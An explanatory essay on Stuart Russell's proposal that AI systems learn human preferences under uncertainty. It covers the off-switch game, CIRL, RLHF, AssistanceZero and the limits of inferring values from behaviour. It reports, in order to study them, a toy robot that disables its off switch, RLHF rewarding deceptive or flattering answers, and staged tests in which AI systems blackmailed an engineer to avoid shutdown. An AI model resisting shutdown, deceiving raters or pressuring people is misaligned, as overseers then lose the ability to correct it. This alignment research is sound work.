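# Humans as an AI's only source of evidence about reward, and the limits of the approach

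## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Engineers normally give an AI system a fixed goal and leave the system to work out how to achieve it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed instead that a machine should serve whatever humans value, start out unsure what that is, and use what people do and say as its evidence. Russell and his colleagues argue that such a machine would have a reason to ask questions, accept correction and let people switch it off. They have worked on the idea since the mid-2010s, mostly through mathematical models of one person and one robot.

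### The trouble with a fixed goal

The designers of a household robot that fetches coffee might give it a reward function, which is a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is. Here the rule assigns 1 for a cup delivered and 0 for no cup. The robot chooses whatever has the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. The rule is almost right, but it leaves out that a baby is asleep beside the kitchen and that the coffee grinder is loud. There is a 10 per cent chance that the owner will come in and switch the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 0.9 if it leaves its switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first, so it disables the switch.

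The robot would resist being switched off even if nobody had programmed a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's explanation: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot would resist a repair to its reward function for the same reason, since waiting for the baby to wake up would mean delivering fewer cups. The designers could add a penalty for noise, but the same problem would arise with the next thing they forgot.

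Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this way of building machines the standard model. He accepts that it may suit puzzles and games, where the rules fully define success. Elsewhere, he thinks there is very little chance that people can write down their objectives completely and correctly. He supports this with examples rather than a proof. One example, which he describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is the widely used algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies set them to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that they learn what users like and also learn to make users' clicks more predictable. He says, more cautiously, that this may be adding to polarisation.

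### Three principles and where they came from

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell set out three principles to replace the standard model:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell wrote the principles for designers, not as commands to type into a machine. He defines both key terms broadly. "Preferences" cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. "Behaviour" includes choices and inaction, commands, requests and permissions, and even artefacts and social structures. For example, a fence round a pond is evidence of preferences because somebody put it there to stop children drowning.

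The third principle has the longest history. In 1998 Russell described inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which he then developed with Andrew Ng. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, whereas IRL starts with a record of someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour would maximise. According to a 2020 profile in Quanta Magazine, Russell was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris metro in 2014 when it struck him that "the aggregate quality of human experience" was what mattered, and therefore what AI was for. That left the question of how a machine would know what that quality was.

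*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) gives two reasons why IRL on its own is a poor answer. First, the robot's aim has to be reward *for the human*, so a robot that infers from watching a person every morning that the person wants coffee should not want coffee for itself. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if alone, whereas someone who knows that a robot is learning will often slow down and teach. The paper therefore models person and robot as players in a cooperative game with one shared reward, which only the person knows. *The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four authors (preprint 2016, conference paper 2017), applies this model to a robot that can disable its own off switch.

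### When uncertainty changes what a machine does

In these models, the machine's uncertainty is a probability distribution over possible reward functions. This distribution is called the prior before the machine takes any evidence into account and the posterior afterwards. A simplified version of an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows the effect of this uncertainty. A robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Its owner cares only about paperclips or only about staples, and each item of the kind the owner cares about is worth one point. The prior assigns each possibility a probability of one half.

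| The robot makes | Reward if only paperclips count | Reward if only staples count | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 0 | 90 | 45 |

If the robot has to act now, it makes 50 of each. A second robot has no doubts, because its designers told it that every paperclip and every staple is worth exactly half a point. It also scores the three options 45, 50 and 45 and makes 50 of each, so an observer could not tell the two robots apart by what they do.

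This holds in general because an average of reward functions is itself a reward function. If P(R) is the probability of each possible reward function R, the expected value of an action *a* is the sum of P(R) × R(*a*) over all the possible R, which is the average reward for *a*. Whatever maximises expected value under uncertainty therefore also maximises the average reward function held with certainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a robot that acts over many steps after its lessons have ended. Uncertainty alone, then, does not make a robot cautious. If it cannot learn more about its reward, it acts as though the average reward function were its fixed goal, and it has the same reasons as the coffee robot to protect that goal.

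Now suppose that before the robot acts, the owner will tell it which item she wants, and that she is always right. The robot then makes 90 of the right item, and its expected reward rises from 50 to 90. The difference of 40 points is the value of information, the most reward the robot should be willing to give up to hear her answer first.

Behaviour is usually less conclusive evidence than that. Suppose the robot can only watch the owner at her own workbench. An owner who values paperclips makes a paperclip 80 per cent of the time and a staple otherwise, and an owner who values staples does the reverse. If she makes a paperclip, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives a probability of (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.8, that she values paperclips. Ninety paperclips then have an expected value of 72, which is 22 points more than the safe 50, and that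 gain is the value of the observation. If the 80 per cent were 55 instead, ninety paperclips would be worth only 49.5, and the robot would make 50 of each whatever it saw. The observation would still shift its probabilities a little, but it would be worth nothing because it could not change the decision. A machine's reason to consult people therefore depends on how well, by its own estimate, their behaviour reflects what they value.

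Russell says his model differs from the standard one in this flow of information about preferences from people to machines while the machines are running. He also finds it strange that AI researchers stopped assuming in the 1980s that a machine knows the state of the world for certain, but kept assuming that it knows its objective. The averaging result is probably part of the explanation. If a model includes no way for the machine to learn more about its reward, there is no point in representing uncertainty about the reward.

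In a 2022 interview in Pocketmags' *ai and uncertainty*, Russell called the machine's uncertainty about human objectives "permanent". That may well be true, but the argument above also requires that people still be able to reduce the uncertainty.

The same reasoning offers a route to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to modify a given utility function so that a machine would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, their best result was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The Berkeley group instead tries to derive acceptance of shutdown from the value of information. Someone who reaches for the switch gives evidence that the machine's plan is bad, and an uncertain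 machine does better with that evidence than without it, provided the person chooses well enough.

### Today's systems and Russell's view of them in 2026

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant, already learns reward from people. People rate or compare the model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and then they train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The reward comes from human behaviour, as the third principle requires. But plain RLHF reduces the ratings to a single estimate of the reward and optimises it as if it were certain, so it doesn't follow the second principle. According to the summary of an autumn 2026 interview in *TI pioneer*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, Russell complains that this kind of training teaches chatbots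 to please their users, even with false answers if necessary. He thinks a system could avoid this if it were never fully certain of its objective and served all of humanity rather than the one user. His claim is about a design and is not based on results from a working system.

*Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* is The Information's interview with Russell from early October 2026, when OpenAI had just dropped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed deceptive behaviour. According to a Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell regrets having used the term "alignment" since 2014, because people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. This is consistent with his proposal, which starts from a machine that does not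 know what humans want. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run, and he wants governments to certify models before release, as they do with airliners.

Another of his recent arguments is harder to reconcile with the three principles. He said at a conference in India that around 2020 the field stopped building machines to pursue set goals and "started just imitating human beings". Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports his argument that because the people who wrote the training data want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, a machine trained to imitate them will probably end up with the same objectives. A second Hindustan Times report of the talk, *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, quotes him as saying that AI systems already "have objectives of their own".

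In 2022 Russell expected the dangerous objectives to be ones that people had put into machines themselves, but he now describes objectives that no designer chose. The first principle assumes that designers can decide a machine's objective, and if Russell is right about imitation, they have partly lost that ability. Imitation also repeats the coffee flaw from 2016 on a much larger scale, because the machines observe what people want and come to want it too. His evidence includes tests in which systems blackmailed an engineer who was about to switch them off. The tests were staged, and the behaviour does not fully justify Russell's word "instinct".

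### Two meanings of "the only source"

Calling humans the only source of evidence about reward can mean two things. The constitutive claim is that human preferences are what make outcomes good or bad, so a machine that has the preferences right has nothing else to get right. The evidential claim is that a machine can learn what is good only from human behaviour. Someone can hold either claim without the other. A person who thinks that only pleasure matters, whatever people prefer, might still think a machine can find out what pleases people only by watching and asking them. Someone who thinks that preferences determine what is good might expect brain scans to reveal them better than choices do.

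Russell's proposal explicitly uses the evidential claim in its third principle, but it is less closely tied to the constitutive claim than it appears. His thought on the metro was about the quality of people's experience, while the principles are about preferences, which can concern things that will never affect a person's experience, such as whether a promise is kept after their death. A designer could also adopt the first principle because human preferences seem the safest or fairest target for a machine, without committing to a theory of value.

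Most of the known difficulties are with the evidential claim. People make mistakes, so their behaviour is a distorted record of what they value. In Russell's example, a machine that assumes perfect rationality might conclude that a chess player who blunders and loses wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs a human model, which is an assumption about how people's behaviour depends on their values. If the model is false, more data can make the machine more confident in the wrong answer. Similarly, if the machine's prior gives the true reward function a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise it. The problem of fully updated deference arises when a machine has learned all it can from people, or expects to, and so has nothing left to gain by deferring to them. The evidential claim may still be true in that case, but it does not guarantee that the machine will keep deferring.

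The constitutive claim also has problems. People's preferences conflict, and some people prefer that others suffer, so "human preferences" is not a single objective to maximise until somebody decides how to combine them and whether to exclude any. Preferences also change over a lifetime, and Russell himself asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the preferences a person has that year, those the person will have in 2035, or some average of the two.

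A machine that can influence people threatens both claims. It might corrupt the evidence by getting people to approve of things they do not value. Or it might change the preferences themselves until they are easy to satisfy, in which case people's behaviour would be quite accurate evidence of the new preferences. Objecting to that outcome requires some standard other than what those people now prefer.

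## Setting up the problem as a game in which only the human knows the reward

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined a game between a person, H, and a robot, R, and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Later papers mostly call it an assistance game. Its formal definition shows how much a designer still has to know in advance.

### The definition

A CIRL game has eight elements.

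| Element | What it is | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | A description that covers everything the reward might depend on |
| A^H | The human's possible actions | A list of the behaviour the robot can learn from, including speech |
| A^R | The robot's possible actions | Its physical moves, and also waiting and asking |
| T(s′ given s, a^H, a^R) | The probability of each next state s′, given the present state and both actions | A model of what actions lead to |
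| Θ | The possible reward parameters θ, one of which is true | Every goal the human might have |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | The reward that both players receive | A rule that turns each θ into numbers |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The prior over starting states and θ, which both players know | The probability of each goal before any evidence |
| γ | A discount between 0 and 1 | How much less a reward counts for each step of delay |

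The game starts with a random draw of a state and a θ from the prior. H sees both, but R sees only the state. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what a player has seen so far, so only H's policy can depend on θ. The best pair of policies has the highest expected value of R(s₀, …; θ) + γR(s₁, …; θ) + γ²R(s₂, …; θ) + ⋯.

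The designer has to list everything the person might want and write a reward function for each possibility, but no longer has to know which one is correct. Designers who forgot the sleeping baby when programming the coffee robot could just as easily leave out every θ in which noise matters. The definition also assumes that θ stays fixed and that H knows it exactly, although people are often unsure what they want.

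The definition of the game doesn't specify how H behaves. In the mathematical analysis, she follows her part of the best pair of policies, one for her and one for the robot. A real robot will meet people who have not solved the game, so its designer also has to add a model of how people actually behave.

### A kitchen with two recipes

Suppose Maya wants either lentil soup or risotto, with equal probability, and her robot has time to start only one dish. The right dish earns 10 points if the robot starts it at once and 8 if it starts a minute late. The wrong dish earns nothing. Maya makes one move during the first minute. Boiling water is worth 2 points with either recipe. Fetching the lentils is worth 1 point if she wants soup, and fetching the rice is worth 1 point if she wants risotto. Before either of them acts, the robot may ask Maya which dish she wants. She answers truthfully, but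 the interruption subtracts 1 point. There is no discounting.

| Plan | Maya's move | Robot's dish | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot guesses at once and Maya boils water | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| The robot asks, then starts the right dish | 2 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 11 |
| The robot waits and Maya acts as if she were alone | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The robot waits and Maya fetches the lentils or the rice | 1 | 8 | 9 |
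| The robot waits and they have a code: boiling water means soup, rice means risotto | 1.5 | 8 | 9.5 |

Asking is the best plan here. If Maya is on the phone and a question would subtract 4 points, asking gives a total of only 8, and waiting is better, provided that she uses her move to inform the robot. If she acted as though she were alone, she would boil water whichever dish she wanted, and the robot would learn nothing by watching her. When she fetches the lentils instead, she gives up 1 point, but the expected value of the robot's dish rises from 4 to 8. If the prior probability of soup were 95 per cent, the robot should start the soup immediately, for an expected total of 11.5.

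Asking, waiting and teaching have no separate rewards in this game. They follow from the shared reward, because each player gains when the robot knows more.

The code in the last row does slightly better than fetching the ingredient every time, because Maya keeps her 2 points on soup nights. But the opposite code, in which boiling water means risotto and lentils mean soup, has the same expected total. If Maya uses one code and the robot uses the other, she boils water for soup and gets risotto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best pair is what two players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly in advance, and they leave the question of how two independent players would arrive there to later research.

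### Solving the game, and why experts can be poor teachers

Finding the best policies for two cooperating players who see different things is extremely hard in general. General algorithms need time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that CIRL games are easier to solve, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not.

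The proof replaces the two players with one imaginary coordinator who sees only what both of them can see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot its policy and gives Maya a rule, such as "boil water if you want soup, fetch rice if you want risotto". It then watches what she does and updates its probabilities for θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. The number of hidden states is just the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible θs. At least one best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ, so the robot needs no other record of the past.

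The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator chooses between rules instead of single actions. Maya's three moves and two recipes allow 3² = 9 rules. With 20 moves and 10 recipes, the coordinator would have to choose between 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, rules at every step.

The paper's other main result is about teaching. In the full version of its office-supplies example, θ can be any number from 0 to 1, a paperclip is worth θ, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The owner makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

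Suppose θ is 0.49. An owner who acts as if alone makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects her to act this way infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's. For any θ, making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who ignores the robot does this only when θ is exactly 0.5. So in some games, a person who knows that the robot expects expert behaviour does better by departing from it.

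Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the size of this effect with simulated humans on a grid. For the first half of each game, the human steered and the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward of a square depended on its distance from either 3 or 10 points, each with a random weight between −1 and 1, and the researchers drew 500 sets of weights. One simulated human took the route with the highest reward. The other gave up some reward to take a route that was more informative to a robot running a standard IRL algorithm.

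The informative human did better on all three measures, including the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights, and the differences were significant (p < 0.0001). In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns about little else, while the informative human visits both good areas. Both humans were programs, so the experiment shows that informative demonstrations help, but not that people give them.

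A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be and found that teaching worked best at an intermediate setting. A robot learns nothing from human behaviour it assumes is random. If it assumes the human is perfectly rational, it expects the same route for many different reward functions, so the teacher can't show it which of them is correct.

### How assistance differs from RLHF

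RLHF fits a reward first and optimises it afterwards. Suppose the developers of Maya's robot had collected ratings of finished dinners, and half the raters had preferred soup and half risotto. The fitted reward would give both dishes the same score, and training would produce a robot that starts either one. Maya could say which she wants, but nothing she does after the first stage can change the reward. In an assistance game, the robot's planning includes Maya, so it can take her future answers into account and put off the one decision that depends on them.

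Rohin Shah and colleagues made this argument in a talk, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (NeurIPS, December 2020). The two approaches are related, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already described learning from demonstrations as a CIRL game in which the robot first learns and then acts alone. Assistance does not separate these two phases.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF can reward deception, because an answer that fools the raters scores as well as a good one. In an assistance game the score depends on θ itself, so fooling the human does not raise it. They also point out that RLHF usually compares single replies, so a clarifying question gets no credit for the better answer it would have led to.

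The point about single replies concerns common practice, and developers could train on whole conversations instead. The point about deception is more fundamental, but it holds only if someone can compute the score from θ during training. That is easy when θ is the plan of a house and the score counts correct blocks. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing task descriptions and having one language model play the user while another, which can see the description, judges whether the assistant completed the task. Fooling the simulated user would not earn the assistant a high score, but fooling the judge would, so the incentive to deceive would weaken without disappearing.

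### AssistanceZero and its Minecraft houses

Most of the assistance games that earlier researchers solved had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a simulator of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The human wants a particular house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, and the assistant doesn't know which of over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses it is. Either player earns 1 point for correctly placing or removing a block and loses 1 point for doing so incorrectly.

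Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a fixed simulated human. An assistant that doesn't know the goal usually loses points when it touches a block, so the PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the reward is no longer shared and the assistant may gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

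The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess and Go. AlphaZero needs the rules and the score to search through possible moves, but an assistant has no access to the score or to what the human will do next. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both from the history of play. For every location, the network estimates the probability of each type of block in the finished house. The search then uses these predictions to calculate the expected reward of different moves. The researchers tested the assistants on houses not used in training.

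| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

These results are for a simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues also had to find a human model that resembled real players. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, half alone and half with a human helper. After five minutes, people had finished 42 per cent of a house, while simulated humans that maximised reward had finished about 96 per cent. Simulated humans that only imitated the recordings were too slow, at about 17 per cent, because small errors built up. The best model combined imitation with planning and reached 44 per cent. Assistants trained with the reward-maximisers performed worst when paired with other human models, which is a practical reason for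 caution about the ideal human assumed in the 2016 theorems.

With the combined human model, the researchers compared AssistanceZero with two other ways of training an assistant. In the first, which resembles language model pretraining, the assistant learns to predict human actions and takes those it is confident about. The second adds supervised fine-tuning, in which the assistant imitates an expert human helper. The simulated human needed 245 actions working alone, 240 with the pretrained assistant, 241 with the fine-tuned one and 179 with AssistanceZero.

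Laidlaw and colleagues did not run full RLHF, so their evidence that assistance beats it is indirect. They argue that raters would struggle to judge single actions, such as whether the assistant should have moved left or up. The fine-tuned assistant also had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise against a simulated human for as long as its designers chose, so part of the performance gap may reflect the amount of practice.

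They then recruited 16 people, who each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. In the other four, participants worked alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When somebody broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break other misplaced blocks itself.

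This is good evidence that designers can solve a large assistance game well enough to help real people. But the participants could see the target house as a translucent blueprint, so they knew θ exactly, as the theory requires. People who ask for help with an essay or a career usually don't know exactly what they want.

### Learning a shared code

AssistanceZero trains against a human model that doesn't change, whereas *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who both learn over many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. In the kitchen example, that would be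 the best code Maya and the robot could have agreed on if they had known every dinner she would want.

Over T rounds, their algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of that best total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on how the human will signal a change of plan, the total shortfall grows only as about √T, and 100 times as many rounds are enough.

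The figure of 63 per cent comes from the maximum coverage problem. Suppose the human's actions serve only as signals and she has *k* of them. The assistant can then use at most *k* different responses, so the two players need the *k* responses that together suit as many of her preferences as possible. Guaranteeing more than 63 per cent of the best answer to this problem is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more in assistance games either, unless RP = NP, a claim about randomised algorithms that most computer scientists think is false. The limit applies to the worst case, and small games like the kitchen are easy to solve exactly.

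The guarantees allow the human's preference to change every round, but only if the sequence is fixed before the game begins. A second impossibility result shows that if an opponent can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, then in some games with two signals and three preferences the pair falls behind by an average of at least a sixth of a point per round, however long it plays. The guarantees also don't cover a person whose preferences change in response to the assistant, even though no opponent is choosing them.

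The guarantees also depend on the human following an algorithm of her own and on the assistant seeing the reward after every round. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the idea that human behaviour is the assistant's only evidence about the reward. If the reward comes from a rating, the assistant is again treating approval as the reward, which is the weakness in RLHF that assistance games are supposed to avoid.

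### Inferring the goal from one action

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) return to a fixed goal and identify games in which a single human action can reveal it. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot's prior probability for A is 20 per cent.

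A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if alone. Putting her block at the side is the only sensible move for A and one of two equally good moves for B. If she does this, the probability of A rises by Bayes' rule to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and adds the side block. Either way, a person who wants A cannot get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term and show that this happens whenever the prior for A is below one third, even if the robot assumes that the person is perfectly rational.

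The proposed robot reasons one step further. A person who wants B and expects an ordinary IRL robot should start on top, because that leaves no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean A. As the robot assumes the person is more rational, the probability it gives A after a side block approaches 1, and it completes the right shape.

They prove that this single extra round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if no two goals share a best signal and signalling does not reduce the team's reward. The computation is then fast, taking time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The kitchen game does not meet the second condition, because Maya gives up a point when she fetches an ingredient instead of boiling water.

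Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the method by calculation on the block example and did not test it with people. They mention an objection from earlier research, that such a robot may misread people who are not trying to teach it, and reply that it gives people more control over the outcome whether or not its model of them is accurate. That is true of someone who knows the code, who can always get the shape she wants. But a person who wants B and doesn't know the code will put her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. With a 20 per cent prior for A, the robot would build the wrong shape in 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, of games with people who don't know the code. The ordinary IRL robot fails in 20 per cent of games with either group, those in which the person wants A. The new robot never fails with people who use the code, so in this example it fails less often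 overall only if more than half of its users are teaching it.

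## Choosing how to read human behaviour as evidence

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's two block-stacking robots draw different conclusions from the same human move because their designers gave them different models of human behaviour. The most common model treats people as noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones and make fewer errors when more is at stake.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

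Let r(c) be the reward a person would get from option c. In the noisily rational model, the probability that she chooses c is

P(c) = exp(r(c)/β) / Σ exp(r(c′)/β),

where the sum runs over all her options c′ and β is the noise level. If β is close to zero, she almost always chooses the best option. If it is very large, she chooses more or less at random. With β = 1, she picks the better of two dishes 73 per cent of the time when it is better by 1 unit, and 95 per cent of the time when it is better by 3.

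Psychologists and economists have long used this formula for explicit choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to almost anything a person does around a robot. (They multiply by β instead of dividing by it, so a larger β in their paper means fewer errors.) For each kind of behaviour, the designer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each of those options would mean for the robot's behaviour.

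| Evidence | The person's options | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two robot behaviours that she sees | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour she could have shown | That behaviour |
| Correction, such as a push on the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Order | Every instruction she could have given | Any behaviour that obeys the instruction |
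| Written reward function | Every function she could have written | What the robot does in training if it maximises that function |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |

If Maya switches off her robot as it rolls towards a rug, she has in effect chosen a path that stops short of the rug over one that continues onto it. The robot can use this preference the next time it plans a route, even if nobody is near the switch. When the robot interprets an order, it also matters what else the person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

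People also give evidence without meaning to. Jeon and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which a robot can reach its goal over either a paved path or a spotless carpet. The carpet would not be spotless if people had been walking on it, so the robot can infer that it should keep off too.

When the pieces of evidence are independent, the robot multiplies their probabilities together. It can also work out which kind of feedback would teach it most. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

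The weak point is that the designer usually has to guess which options the person had. If Maya makes instant coffee because the espresso machine is broken, a robot that doesn't know about the fault will conclude that she prefers instant.

### The same choices under different noise levels

A person picks A over B in 7 of 10 trials. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that A is better by 1 unit or that B is. With β = 1, each choice is e (about 2.7) times as likely if the chosen option is the better one. The odds for A are therefore e⁷/e³, or e⁴, which is about 55 to 1. With β = 0.5, that factor is e² instead, and the odds are e⁸.

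| Noise level β | How often she picks the better option | Odds for A after 7 of 10 | Remaining probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 7 to 1 | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 55 to 1 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2,981 to 1 | 0.03% |

If giving her the wrong item would lose 100 points and asking would lose 1, the robot should ask when β is 1, because it would otherwise lose 1.8 points on average. When β is 0.5, it should not ask, even though her behaviour is the same in both cases.

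The choices contain some information about β. Someone with a β of 0.5 should pick the better option almost nine times in ten, and picking it 7 times out of 10 is about three times as likely with a β of 1 as with a β of 0.5. But the robot can estimate β this way only because it already knows that the gap is 1 unit. If it has to learn the gap as well, it can't distinguish a gap of 2 units with β = 2 from a gap of 1 with β = 1, because both give exactly the same choice probabilities.

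The calculation also treats the ten trials as ten separate pieces of evidence. But A may simply be at the front of the cupboard, and the person may usually take whatever is nearest. If so, the choices are evidence only of where A is kept, yet after 70 choices of A in 100 trials, a robot with β = 1 would give odds of e⁴⁰ to 1 (about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ to 1) that A is better.

### A written reward function as evidence

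*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to the flawed reward functions that designers write. In the paper's example, a fictional engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target without driving over too much grass. She gives it 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and tests it on maps that contain only these three kinds of ground, without ever thinking about lava.

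Alice's function doesn't mention lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight through lava. The proposed robot instead assumes that Alice tends to write functions that produce good behaviour *on the training maps*. Those maps have no lava, so a function with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one with none. The robot therefore doesn't treat her omission as evidence about the value of lava, and keeps its prior probabilities for that value.

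That is the right kind of uncertainty, but it does not keep the robot out of the lava. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will take the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add a separate rule, under which the robot samples reward functions from its posterior and plans for the worst of them at every step.

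They tested this on simulated maps with 5 per cent lava, and their robots drove into lava less often than robots that took Alice's function literally. This was true even when the robots had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 raw numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when Alice had defined her rewards using a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robots. The proposed robots had a harder inference because they reasoned about ground that the classifier had already labelled.

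This rule also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their model treats a designer's mistakes as random, but real designers may tend to make the same mistakes. They did not test the model with people.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

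So far the robot has known roughly how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether it could learn this from behaviour too. Their "planner" is everything that turns a person's values into actions, including her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the planner and the reward function produce together.

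In the best case for the robot, it already knows exactly what the person would do in any situation. Even then, if Maya always chooses coffee over tea, three explanations fit her behaviour.

| Explanation | Her planner | Her reward | How the robot should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the option with the highest reward | Coffee 1, tea 0 | Make coffee |
| Anti-rational | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Coffee −1, tea 0 | Keep coffee away from her |
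| Indifferent | Takes coffee whatever the rewards are | Coffee 0, tea 0 | It makes no difference |

An anti-rational person has a negative β in the noisy-choice formula. With β = −1, the 7 choices of A out of 10 would give odds of 55 to 1 for B.

The same construction works for a whole lifetime of behaviour. The rational version gives 1 point to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational version reverses both the reward and the planner, and in the indifferent version the planner ignores the reward. Watching her for longer cannot help, because all three versions predict the same behaviour in every situation. If her planner can be anything, any reward function is compatible with her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem, that whatever a machine does, it cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

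When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any explanation must reproduce Maya's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The three explanations above are hardly any longer. The rational one adds "give this a point" and "take the option with the most points", the anti-rational one adds two minus signs, and the indifferent one adds a reward of zero.

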